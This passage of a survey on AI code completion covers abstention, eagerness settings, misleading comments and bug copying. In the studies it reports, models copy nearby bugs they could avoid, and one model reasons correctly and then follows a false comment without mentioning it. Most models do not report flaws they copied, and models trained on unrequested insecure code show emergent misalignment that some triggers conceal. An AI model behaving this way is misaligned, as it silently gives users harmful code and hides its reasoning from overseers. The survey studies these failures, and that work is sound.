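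The ratio in the last row was the most useful score. Microsoft built this test from situations in which a user had accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected it or received none. An LLM judge assesses the new suggestion based on the earlier one and its outcome. Candidates with a better ratio tended to get fewer dismissals in both groups, but the ratio did not predict retained text.

Some of the failure is statistical. Each correlation rests on only 8 to 10 experiments, and only candidates that did well offline reached users, so the range of scores to compare is narrow. The offline tests also leave out most of what the editor does, such as showing the same suggestion twice or showing it too late. The experiments showed that such details can change users' responses by 10% or more.

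### Suggesting nothing

Suggesting nothing is often best when the context doesn't settle what the programmer wants. Early tools used a separate filter to decide when to do this. According to Jackson and colleagues, Copilot in 2022 calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tested a more elaborate filter on 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. It could hide a quarter of the suggestions, about 42,000, while ensuring that programmers would have rejected at least 95% of those hidden. The hidden suggestions would have included up to 2,100 useful ones.

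Newer models learn during training to abstain from suggesting edits. Microsoft grades empty answers with separate instructions because it found that deciding whether to suggest an edit differs from judging the edit's quality. Grading abstention leniently in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better with users. In one offline test, the released model suggested nothing in 47% of situations.

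Three 2025 updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions illustrate the effect. GitHub reports how each changed the rates at which the editor showed suggestions, users accepted them and users hid them. Multiplying the changes in the show and acceptance rates gives the approximate change in the number of accepted suggestions.

| Release | Shown | Acceptance rate | Hidden | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
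|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

In May, the model made almost a fifth fewer suggestions, but users accepted as many as before, so the missing ones were mostly unwanted. By November, the same trend seems to have removed a few useful suggestions too.

A missing suggestion is harder to learn from than a bad one, because the user has nothing to accept or dismiss. Cursor's simplified reward is 0 when the model makes no suggestion, whether or not the user would have welcomed one. Recorded editing sessions can sometimes show whether a suggestion would have helped. For example, if the model made no suggestion after `def total_due(orders):` and the programmer then typed exactly the code that was predictable from `count_due`, a suggestion would have been useful.

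### Low, medium and high eagerness

Programmers disagree about how often a tool should suggest code. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes three settings that let Copilot users choose. Low eagerness produces fewer and smaller suggestions, high eagerness produces more and larger ones, and medium leaves the default behaviour unchanged. The same model handles all three. The editor adds a short tag containing the word "low" or "high" to the prompt for those settings and adds nothing for medium.

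To train the model, the team measured eagerness by edit distance, the number of characters that a suggestion changes, which is zero if the model abstains. For each training prompt, the team collected answers from several versions of the model, removed the poor answers and sorted the rest by edit distance. Answers with small edits became examples of low eagerness, and those with large edits became examples of high eagerness. Reinforcement learning then improved the quality of suggestions while preserving the three behaviours.

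In their demonstration, a programmer types `class ModelManager:`. At low eagerness, Copilot makes five small suggestions and leaves the programmer to decide which functions the class needs and what they should check. At high eagerness, it makes three larger ones and adds an error for attempts to remove a model that doesn't exist. The programmer may want that error, but hasn't asked for it.

The first version of the method required other models with different levels of eagerness, and the team would have had to repeat the work for each new model. The team therefore switched to reinforcement learning combined with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from another model's assessment of them.

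Edit distance measures how much a suggestion changes, not how much it assumes. For `total_due`, the plain sum is 31 characters shorter than the version that leaves out cancelled orders. If both passed the quality filter, the plain sum would become the example of low eagerness, even though it would charge customers for orders they had cancelled. A programmer who chooses the low setting to be careful with billing code could get a shorter function that makes the riskier assumption.

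## Missing, outdated and false signals

A completion can be wrong even when all the code around it works correctly. The programmer writing `total_due` wants to leave out cancelled orders, and the suggestion can fail to reflect that in at least five ways.

| Problem | What the billing file contains | Likely suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing purpose | Only the first line, `def total_due(orders):` | A plain sum |
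| Unusual purpose | One clue, such as `count_due`, against the many functions in public code that add up everything | A plain sum, if the clue is too weak |
| Outdated comment | `# Cancelled orders count towards the total`, which was true until the shop changed its policy | A plain sum |
| False name | A helper called `active_orders` that returns every order from active customers, cancelled or not | A sum over `active_orders(orders)` |
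| Conflicting signals | A docstring that excludes cancelled orders, below the outdated comment | Either version |

More context helps with the first two problems but can make the others worse, because the editor may add another outdated comment or misleading name to the prompt.

### When the purpose is nowhere in the context

Sun, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Complete It!*, looked for what unhelpful suggestions have in common. They had no records of suggestions that programmers had rejected, so they made their own cases by cutting Java functions at random points and giving 383 of the first parts to Copilot. Two of the researchers judged whether each suggestion matched the next ten tokens of the original or achieved the same purpose. They rated 200 of the 383 (52%) unhelpful, then went through those prompts together to find the causes, allowing more than one per prompt.

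| Pattern in the prompt | Prompts | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs code from elsewhere in the project, such as the methods of a custom class | 180 | 90% |
| Neither names nor comments reveal the purpose | 155 | 78% |
| Meaningless names, such as `ss` for a string in lower case | 94 | 47% |
| The code is already finished, so there is nothing to add | 4 | 2% |

In the `total_due` example, the name of the `status` field fits the first pattern and the rule about cancelled orders fits the second. The prompts in this experiment left out code from other files and from below the cursor. Current editors send both to the model, so the first pattern is probably less common today.

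The shares are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because the researchers didn't count the same patterns among the 183 prompts that led to helpful suggestions, where project-specific code may also have been common. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* cites the study as evidence that unaccepted completions often stem from underspecified intent, but no programmers accepted or rejected completions in that study. Programmers at work also reject suggestions because they don't want one at that moment, which *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes from the model being unable to produce a good one.

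A second experiment by Sun and colleagues gives better support. They trained small models to predict a completion's accuracy from the prompt alone. The best one could reject 20% of prompts with 97.4% precision. The researchers again judged acceptance themselves, and the rate rose from 27.4% to 33.0% for the remaining suggestions. Many failures are therefore predictable before the large model writes anything, though the small model may partly be detecting difficult code instead of missing information. In the proposed design, the editor notifies the programmer when it holds back a request, and the programmer can add detail or send it anyway.

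### When the usual pattern is not the wanted one

Sometimes the file contains a clue, but the models follow common practice instead. For example, they wrote JSON for the `serialize_data` function, which needed XML, despite the version tag in the surrounding code.

The misleading pattern can also come from the file itself. Dai and colleagues describe a Java file in which the programmer was setting up a table and next wanted a custom renderer, the component that draws a cell, for the header in the table's corner. DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and several other models kept setting up the corner, reusing names from nearby lines. They also called unsuitable classes from other files. The researchers' own model chose the right renderer. The researchers picked this case to show their model's strengths, so it is not evidence of how common the error is.

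Every signal in that file was accurate. The same could happen in the billing file if `total_shipped` and `total_refunded` both sum whole lists because their callers have already filtered them. A model that copies the pattern into `total_due` would write an unfiltered sum, and the new function would be the only error in the file.

### Outdated comments

Programmers often change code and leave its description alone, which *CASCADE* (2026), a method for finding such mismatches, calls a common oversight. The billing file might look like this a year after the shop changed its policy:

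```python
# Cancelled orders count towards the total.

def count_due(orders):
    return sum(1 for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")

def total_due(orders):
```

A colleague could check the version history to see whether the comment or the condition is newer. A completion model receives no dates, and its edit history includes the change only if the programmer has just made it.

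The weight a model should give the comment depends on how often such comments are out of date. In the earlier example, `count_due` raised the probability that the programmer wants the filter to 72%, or odds of 18 to 7. Suppose that a comment like this appears in 30% of files whose author wants to include cancelled orders, and in 2% of files whose author doesn't, because it is left over from an earlier policy. The odds become 18 × 0.02 to 7 × 0.30, and the probability falls to 15%. If leftover comments were five times as common, the probability would fall only to 46%. A model that learned from well-kept public projects could therefore give the comment too much weight in a neglected company codebase.

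### False comments and names

As the tests by Shen and colleagues showed, a false name can be worse than an uninformative one.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how false text affects models' reasoning about finished code, rather than code completion. It gave models a complete Python function and an input, and asked what the function returns. The 1,279 questions came from two collections, one with 800 about short artificial functions and the other with 479 about 85 human solutions to LeetCode puzzles. The researchers added three kinds of false text, none of which changes what a function returns.

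The table shows an invented example of each kind, applied to a correct `total_due` function. The function is called with an active order of 30 and a cancelled order of 12, so it should return 30. The drops in pass@1 are in percentage points, averaged over 17 models, and are listed first for models answering at once and then for models working through the code step by step.

| False text | Example | Drop, direct answer | Drop, step by step |
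|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive comment | `# This condition has no effect on the result` | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Print statement | `print("The status of an order is never used")` | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Hint comment | `# The return value is 42` | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and some smaller ones. When they answered directly and saw no false text, they got between 35% and 72% of the questions right. Hints lowered accuracy more on the harder LeetCode functions (17.8 points) than on the artificial ones (7.1 points), which suggests that models rely on a hint when they can't easily work out the answer.

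Working step by step didn't always stop models from following false comments. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to find the length of the longest stretch of the list 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. The answer is 4, but a comment beside the last line gave the return value as 3. The model traced the loop correctly, recorded that the result had reached 4, and then wrote that the final value was 3. Without the comment, it followed the same steps and answered 4. In another case, GPT-4o correctly worked out what a function put into a dictionary, but then concluded, in line with a false comment, that this step had no effect. It never mentioned the comment in its written reasoning.

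Telling the models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. On the LeetCode functions, GPT-4o scored 64.5% without false text, 45.7% with false descriptive comments, and 45.9% with those comments and the instruction to ignore them. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it scored without false text.

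Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length. With false hints, DeepSeek-R1 lost less than three percentage points on either collection, but OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 100% to about 72% on the LeetCode functions. Current models may well resist such text better, since larger and newer models mostly resisted it better in these tests.

The size of these drops doesn't carry over to completion. The models were chat models reading finished code that fully determined the answer, so they should have ignored every comment. They gave the comments weight anyway, and that finding does carry over. A completion model also has little time to reason, so its situation is closer to the tests where models answered directly and false comments did more harm.

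### Comments written from faulty code

A comment can also be false because its author described what faulty code does instead of what it should do. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* tested this with two small models trained to correct faulty Java methods. Comments that GPT-3.5 wrote from the corrected method raised the share of exact fixes by CodeT5+, the smaller model, from 2.78% to 9.80%. Comments it wrote from the faulty method lowered the share slightly, from 2.78% to 2.67%. A version of CodeT5+ trained without comments fell from 3.26% to 2.92%. The results for DeepSeek-Coder were similar.

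The large gain is partly an artefact, because a description of the corrected method can reveal the correction. It makes sense that describing the faulty method gave no gain, since such a comment adds nothing that isn't already in the code. Pan and colleagues also found that, in code generation, comments from solutions that failed their tests gave no reliable benefit.

This matters for completion because many editors can write documentation on request. If a programmer accepts the plain sum for `total_due` and then asks for a docstring, the tool will probably write "Return the total amount of all orders," which makes the mistake look intentional. The next time the model completes a related function, it receives both the code and a docstring that supports it, but the docstring was generated from the code and isn't independent evidence.

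Generated comments can also be wrong about code that works. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) checked 540 comments that three models had written for Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model. One model wrote that a method accepts every compression format on a list, while the developer's own comment limited it to four. The researchers could not see this limit in the code, so the model could not have inferred it from the code.

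### When following the comment is right

In *CodeCrash*, following a false comment is always a mistake, because the task is to work out what the code does. In completion, the model has to work out what the programmer wants, and the existing code may not do that. In an example from the bug-fixing study, the line `return sorted(list)` is correct if the programmer wants uppercase and lowercase letters sorted separately, and a bug otherwise. Only a comment or some other statement of purpose could show which the programmer wants. If a docstring excludes cancelled orders but the function body adds up all orders, the docstring is probably right.

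The instruction-following study by Sun and colleagues provides rare figures from a completion task. They measured how often a model followed contradictory instructions and how often its code still passed the original tests. The table gives pass@1 in percent for DeepSeek-Coder on short functions. The base model received the instruction in a comment, and the IFIM model received it in a separate section.

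| Model | No instruction | Correct instruction | Contradictory instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.6 | 84.6 | 59.6 |
| IFIM | 76.6 | 93.6 | 56.7 |

For the base model, a correct comment added 16 points and a contradictory one took away 9. If q is the share of comments that contradict what the programmer wants, comments still help on average as long as

(1 − q) × 84.6 + q × 59.6 > 68.6

which holds for q below 64%. For the IFIM model, the limit is 46%, because a model that follows instructions more closely also loses more when they are wrong. Few projects can have comments as bad as that, so ignoring comments altogether would be a poor policy. This calculation treats every failed test as equally costly, though, and a wrong total on a customer's invoice costs more than a missing suggestion.

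Comments also differ in useful ways that averages don't show. Comments about implementation are the most likely to go out of date because the details change often, and the code is a better source for them. If a comment mentions a `cancelled` field but the `Order` class has only `status`, the model should use `status`. A comment that states a business rule deserves more weight, because the code can't show whether the rule is intended. A line the programmer has just typed deserves the most weight, even if it contradicts the rest of the file.

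### Making models report the conflict

When two signals conflict, a model can pick one silently or point out the problem. In *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on faulty programming requests. They took 600 problems from two standard collections and made three faulty versions of each: one with misleading comments or hints added, one with a randomly chosen detail such as a constant deleted, and one with an important condition deleted. They tested each of the 1,800 versions with and without an instruction to check the request for errors. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model reported the fault.

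| Model | All faults, no instruction | All faults, told to check | Misleading text, no instruction | Misleading text, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 | 77 | 59 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 81 | 29 | 86 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 71 | 16 | 75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16 | 46 | 16 | 44 |

GPT-4.1 could detect most of the faults but usually reported them only when told to look. The experiment tested code generation from a written request, where a model can answer in words. It didn't measure how often models objected to sound requests, so models told to look for faults may also have raised false alarms, which would be especially annoying while a developer is typing.

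A standing instruction seems to be enough to make coding agents report conflicts between code and documentation. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes adding one sentence to the agent's instructions that tells it to follow the existing code where the two disagree and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, both agents in the study reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Following the code is wrong when the code is at fault, but the programmer can then see the conflict and correct either side.

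Ghost text doesn't come with a reply where the model could point out that a comment conflicts with the code. A completion model could suggest nothing, but the programmer wouldn't know why. It could write a warning as a comment, but the programmer would have to delete it. A separate tool that checks comments in the background fits better with typing, and researchers have built several. *DocPrism* (2025) uses a language model to find fragments of code and documentation that conflict, and highlights them with an explanation.

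Asking a model whether a comment matches its code works less well than running tests generated from the comment. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing checks, including asking a model, and none gave significantly different results for accurate and inaccurate comments. When they had a model write tests from the comments and ran them against the code, accurate comments led to more passing tests. *CASCADE* also generates tests to find conflicts.

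From the comment "Cancelled orders count towards the total", such a tool might write a test that expects 42 for an order of 30 and a cancelled order of 12. A finished `total_due` that skips cancelled orders returns 30, so the test fails. The failure shows that the comment and the code conflict, but not which one is wrong. While the function is still empty, there is no code to test, and the outdated comment goes into the prompt unchecked.

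## Flawed code in the context, and whether the model is misaligned

An outdated comment can mislead a model about code that works, but the code above the cursor can also be wrong. Suppose a colleague wrote `count_due` as a loop:

```python
def count_due(orders):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(orders)):
        if orders[i].status != "cancelled":
            count += 1
    return count
```

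Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the customer's first order. The function still runs without error and returns a plausible number. If the programmer types `def total_due(orders):` below it, a model that continues in the same style may write another loop over `range(1, len(orders))`, and the shop would never charge for a customer's first order.

Training teaches a base model to do roughly this. It learns to predict what programmers wrote, including their mistakes, and a programmer who made a mistake in one function is more likely than others to make one in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of files have a careless author, and that careless authors get 30% of their functions wrong while careful ones get 5% wrong. Without other information about a file, a perfect predictor would put the chance of a mistake in each function at 10% (0.2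 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05). Each faulty function is six times as likely to come from a careless author, so three of them multiply the odds of carelessness by 216, from 1:4 to 54:1. The predictor would then put the chance of a mistake in the next function at almost 30%, which may be accurate, but the programmer still wants a function without mistakes.

### Intent misalignment

Chen and colleagues treated this conflict as a problem of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. They distinguished it from a lack of skill, which should matter less as models improve. A model that can write correct code, but writes faulty code because the code around the cursor is faulty, may keep doing so even as it becomes more capable.

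An older definition counts a model as aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Since it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, Chen and colleagues wrote a definition that experiments could test. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and if it is capable of both

1. outputting A, and
2. distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

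In the billing file, A is a loop over every order and B is a loop that starts at 1. The second condition matters because people sometimes want faulty code. For example, a teacher might be writing bug-finding exercises. A model that couldn't tell the teacher's file from the billing file would not be misaligned in this sense for writing B in the billing file.

"Capable" here includes abilities that someone could bring out with a better prompt, with further training on much less data than the original training used, or by altering the model's internals. It also includes any ability required for another task the model can do. The conditions for misalignment are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned.

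### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues used 158 problems from HumanEval and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 of them. One solution should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns an empty result if the caller names the planet farther from the Sun first.

They then had Codex models of different sizes solve each problem after three kinds of context:

- three other problems with correct solutions
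- three other problems with subtly faulty solutions
- no other problems

Some prompts also contained a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

Codex solved fewer problems after the faulty examples than after the correct ones. The difference grew with model size, and the instruction reduced it only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so an ordinary prompt didn't get the best code it could write.

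Codex's results after correct examples are good evidence that it could write better code, which is the first condition. For the second, Chen and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that a little further training would teach the model to detect the instruction.

The faulty examples solved different problems from the one Codex was given, so it had no particular line to copy. It wrote worse code in general, as the calculation about careless authors would predict. The same account could explain the growing gap, because a subtle bug can only affect the predictions of a model able to detect it.

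### Confusion as an alternative explanation

Another possibility is that Codex could not write good code after the faulty examples because such prompts were very different from anything in its training data. The failure would then be a lack of robustness, and the first condition would not hold, because it requires the model to be capable of A in the situation where it outputs B.

Chen and colleagues thought confusion from unusual input was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there, such as off-by-one loops and single-character typos. The effect of model size also counts somewhat against confusion, since larger models usually handle unusual input better. However, larger models also pick up more from examples in the prompt, whatever those examples contain.

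The researchers admitted in a footnote that their definition "has various problems and subtleties" but didn't list them. One problem is that "much less data" sets no clear limit, so almost any model could count as capable of almost anything after enough further training. The definition also depends on what the user prefers, which is easy to establish for a loop that skips an order but not for a choice on which the user has no settled view.

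They didn't expect such behaviour to do much harm in 2021. They were concerned that later models might learn from users' approval to write code that looks good on careful reading but does something undesirable.

### Early evidence from completion models

At about the same time, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested the security of Copilot's suggestions. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive continuation could introduce a known type of security weakness. Copilot generated 1,689 completed programs from these, and about 40% were vulnerable. Because they chose situations prone to mistakes, the share in everyday programming was probably lower.

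In one of their experiments, Pearce and colleagues varied the context and requested up to 25 suggestions for each version of the prompt. The programs all needed a function that deletes an email address from a database. If the function pastes the address directly into the database command, an attacker can type part of a command instead of an address, which is called SQL injection. A safe function sends the address separately from the command.

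| Change to the prompt | Usable suggestions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| Another database function added, written safely | 18 | 0 |
| Another database function added, written unsafely | 18 | 17 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 25 | 10 |
| A note added that an SQL injection weakness had been fixed | 25 | 12 |

A single neighbouring function changed the share of vulnerable suggestions from 24% to 0% when it was safe, and to 94% when it was unsafe. Comments about security didn't help. The number of vulnerable suggestions was higher with them, though with so few suggestions this could be chance. The unsafe function contained the same pattern that Copilot went on to use, so this effect is more specific than the general decline in the Codex experiment.

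Two years later, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied mistakes in the unfinished function itself. The programmer might have typed this:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.status == "cancelled":
```

If they meant to type `!=`, the obvious next line, `total += order.amount`, would add up only the cancelled orders. But a model could still make the function correct by writing `continue`, which makes Python skip to the next order, and then adding up the rest. Dinh and colleagues therefore call such a mistake a potential bug, meaning a small change to the start of a program that makes a previously correct continuation fail.

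The researchers made 1,896 test cases by reversing an operator in HumanEval solutions, for example changing plus to minus. For a second set, they paired rejected programs from programming contests with accepted ones by the same user. The table gives pass@1 in percent for CodeGen, an open model with 2 billion parameters.

| What the model started from | HumanEval | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
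| Correct first part | 54.9 | 37.8 |
| First part with a potential bug | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| No first part, only the task description | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Suspicious line rewritten, then completed | 24.9 | 7.2 |
| Completed, then repaired by another model | 23.6 | 4.7 |

The model did worse when it started from flawed code than when it started from none. Dinh and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model would treat the unfinished code as a hint and at worst discard it. Rewriting the suspicious line or repairing the completed code helped, but the model still did much worse than it did with a correct start.

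This is weaker evidence of misalignment than the Codex experiment. The correct first part supplied some of the answer, so 54.9% overstates what the model could do alone. An ordinary completion model also can't discard what the programmer has typed, and after some mistakes there may be no reasonable continuation that works.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, studied mistakes that can be fixed by changing one statement, such as calling the wrong method. They collected 16,899 such mistakes that developers had made and later corrected in Java projects. They gave Codex and similar models the code that came before each mistake, which was the same in the faulty and corrected versions. Most completions matched neither version. Among the rest, the mistake was up to twice as common as the fix.

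Here the preceding code wasn't necessarily flawed, so the mistakes came from the models' general habits or from memorized code. The projects were public, and developers had taken about 240 days on average to fix mistakes of this kind, so the faulty versions may well have been in the training data. The test locations also weren't typical, because a developer had already made a mistake at each one. Codex gave the faulty and corrected statements about the same probability, so a code editor couldn't use the model's confidence to filter out the mistakes. Adding automatically generated comments to the prompt reduced the mistakes for most models.

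### Bug copying in later models

Newer models made the same kind of mistake. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them, including GPT-4o, by giving each model the code before 546 past bugs in Java projects and comparing the next line it wrote with the original mistake and the later fix. On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 faulty ones. GPT-4 correctly completed 12.27% of the lines where the bugs had occurred, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines.

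Of the faulty lines, 44.44% were identical to the historical mistake, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%. Such a high share for one of the strongest models in the test suggests that it had memorised some of the faulty code, though short lines can match by chance and a model may make a mistake for the same reason a person did. Like the study of single-statement bugs, this test covered only places where programmers had already made mistakes, so it doesn't show how often models introduce bugs elsewhere.

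The closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment comes from ETH Zurich, where Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five recent models working as coding agents. One of their experiments resembles filling a gap:

1. They found 20 past flaws in C and C++ projects that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and cut out the code around each.
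2. They described what the missing code should do without mentioning the flaw.
3. They made two versions of each project. In one, similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't.
4. The agent explored the project and wrote the missing code.
5. They ran the resulting program on an input known to crash the flawed version.

All five models wrote safe code less often when the similar code lacked the check. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers also added instructions to the task:

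| Instruction | Difference between the two versions, across models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The researchers asked three of the models whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, and the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its answers that contained vulnerable code and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

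In a separate branch of the conversation, the researchers asked the models why they had written the flawed code. In 76.5% of cases, the model said it had followed other code with a similar flaw. A model's explanation after the fact may not describe the real cause, but the comparison between the two versions of the project also points to the existing flawed code.

These results fit the 2021 definition fairly well. A model that can name the missing check can presumably write it, and a model that lists its absence as a bug can tell what the user would want. The success rate with safe neighbouring code is weaker evidence of capability, because the model could copy the check from that code. In the roughly 30% of cases where the model didn't find the flaw even when asked, it may not have known the code was flawed.

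Agents have more time than completion models and choose what to read, so the effect may not be the same size in ghost text. Next edit suggestions also draw on the programmer's edit history, which can contain flawed patterns. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) tests whether a model carries over an unsafe database command from that history when the code around the cursor uses safe ones. In their review of earlier research, Sun and colleagues report that insecure patterns in the context an editor collects, including the edit history, can spread into next edit suggestions.

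### How far training has closed the gap

Chen and colleagues suggested several remedies in 2021. Developers could remove buggy code from the training data, label code by quality and then ask the model for good code, or reward correct answers, as judged by people with the help of automatic tests. Most current models have had extensive training on requests and rewards, and the results suggest that this has solved part of the problem.

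One sign of progress is that current models seem to copy particular flaws more than general carelessness. In a second experiment, the ETH Zurich researchers had agents write 96 small web applications alongside finished ones that the task didn't require. When the neighbouring applications had flaws that could also occur in the new one, the share of results that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average than with no neighbours. Safe neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. When the neighbours' flaws couldn't occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent.

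In the Codex experiment, by contrast, bugs in unrelated functions were enough to make the model's code worse. The two studies measured different things, and the newer one used agents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the results are what one would expect if training on requests and rewards had taught models not to imitate a careless author but had left them inclined to reuse nearby code.

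Instructions also work better than they did for Codex, but they don't separate safe code from unsafe code well. In the web application tests, warning agents about bugs in existing code reduced the benefit of safe code nearby as well as the harm from unsafe code, so the agents seemed to rely less on all existing code. A general reminder about security brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% on the C and C++ tasks when the similar code was safe, but only to 68% when it wasn't.

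Instruction tuning seems to have made little difference in open models that complete code directly. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), when comments in the file called for vulnerable code, base models produced it 86.5% of the time and instruction-tuned models 84.5%.

The kind of reward also affects whether training encourages bugs. Ant Group's reward for matching the developer's next change also rewards the model for repeating the developer's bug. Similarly, a reward for acceptance rewards bugs that the programmer misses. A reward based on tests would penalise the loop that starts at 1 if the tests included a customer with a single order.

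### Matching, correcting or reporting

Even a model with every necessary skill would need an aim for cases where the file and the programmer's wishes seem to conflict. In the billing file it could do one of three things:

- Match the file. `total_due` also starts at 1. The count and the total on each invoice agree, and both are wrong.
- Correct silently. `total_due` covers every order, but `count_due` still skips the first. The total is right, and a customer with three active orders gets an invoice that reads "2 orders" with the price of three.
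- Correct and report. The model writes `total_due` properly and also draws attention to the loop in `count_due`.

Matching the existing code is sometimes right. If the list comes from a spreadsheet whose first row contains column headings, `range(1, len(orders))` is correct, and a version of `total_due` that started at index 0 would fail on the heading row. Programmers also generally want new code to resemble the old. Sun and colleagues see the deeper difficulty as deciding when consistency is appropriate and when security requires departing from it.

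A rough calculation shows when reporting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the skipped item is deliberate, and suppose wrong code does 100 units of harm and reading a notice does 2. On average, matching the file then does 100 × (1 − p) units of harm, and correcting silently does 100 × p. Reporting does about 2, provided the programmer reads the notice and decides correctly, so it is the best choice when p is between 0.02 and 0.98. For an obvious typing error p is close to 0, so the model might as well correct it without comment.

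Chen and colleagues wrote that a fully aligned code model would always write the best code it could, wouldn't deliberately introduce bugs, and would follow the user's instructions. This definition rules out copying a bug but leaves open whether the model should mention the bug it found.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value instead of following instructions literally.

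Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the document in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Under the document, models should also control and communicate side effects. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and check with people when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection.

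In the billing file, these principles favour correcting and reporting. The model would put the intention to charge for every active order ahead of the pattern in `count_due`, and would show that it had made this assumption. A chat model or agent can do so in a sentence. Ghost text has no room for an explanation, but a model that returns a list of changes could propose a correction to `count_due` as its next edit, so the programmer would see the discrepancy. If the first row does contain headings, the programmer can reject the edit.

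The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect it. It covers only OpenAI's models, while many completion tools use others. Without being asked, neither of the two OpenAI models in the ETH Zurich tests reported the flaws it had copied.

### Insecure code that nobody requested

Whether the user wanted flawed code also affects what a model learns from writing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained chat models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

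In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Models trained on these examples did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The original researchers suggested that the model generalises from the assistant's apparent intentions, which are probably bad if it slips in insecure code unasked but need not be if the user requested it.

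Dubiński and colleagues found that the request offers less protection than it seemed to. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the examples with requests and then asked it general questions. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions alone, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, similar to the training examples. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect (0.3%), and models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

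Mixing harmless data into the training set can also hide misalignment. When 20% of the training examples contained unrequested insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o normally gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to write its answers as a piece of Python text, the share rose to 22.3%. A test using only everyday questions can therefore miss misbehaviour that appears when the prompt looks like code. The experiments trained chat models on deliberately selected examples, so they don't show that ordinary completion training causes misalignment.

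## Confirming intent: candidate descriptions, tests, questions and review

If nothing in the file shows whether a shop charges for cancelled orders, even a model that always writes its best code has to guess. The programmer can check the guess before the model writes the function by choosing a description, judging a test or answering a question. Otherwise, they have to read the code to catch a wrong guess.

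### Choosing a description

Li and colleagues added such a check to their method of inferring a docstring before writing code. The model proposes three docstrings, the developer picks one and can change a few words, and the model writes a body to match. For `total_due`, the candidates might be:

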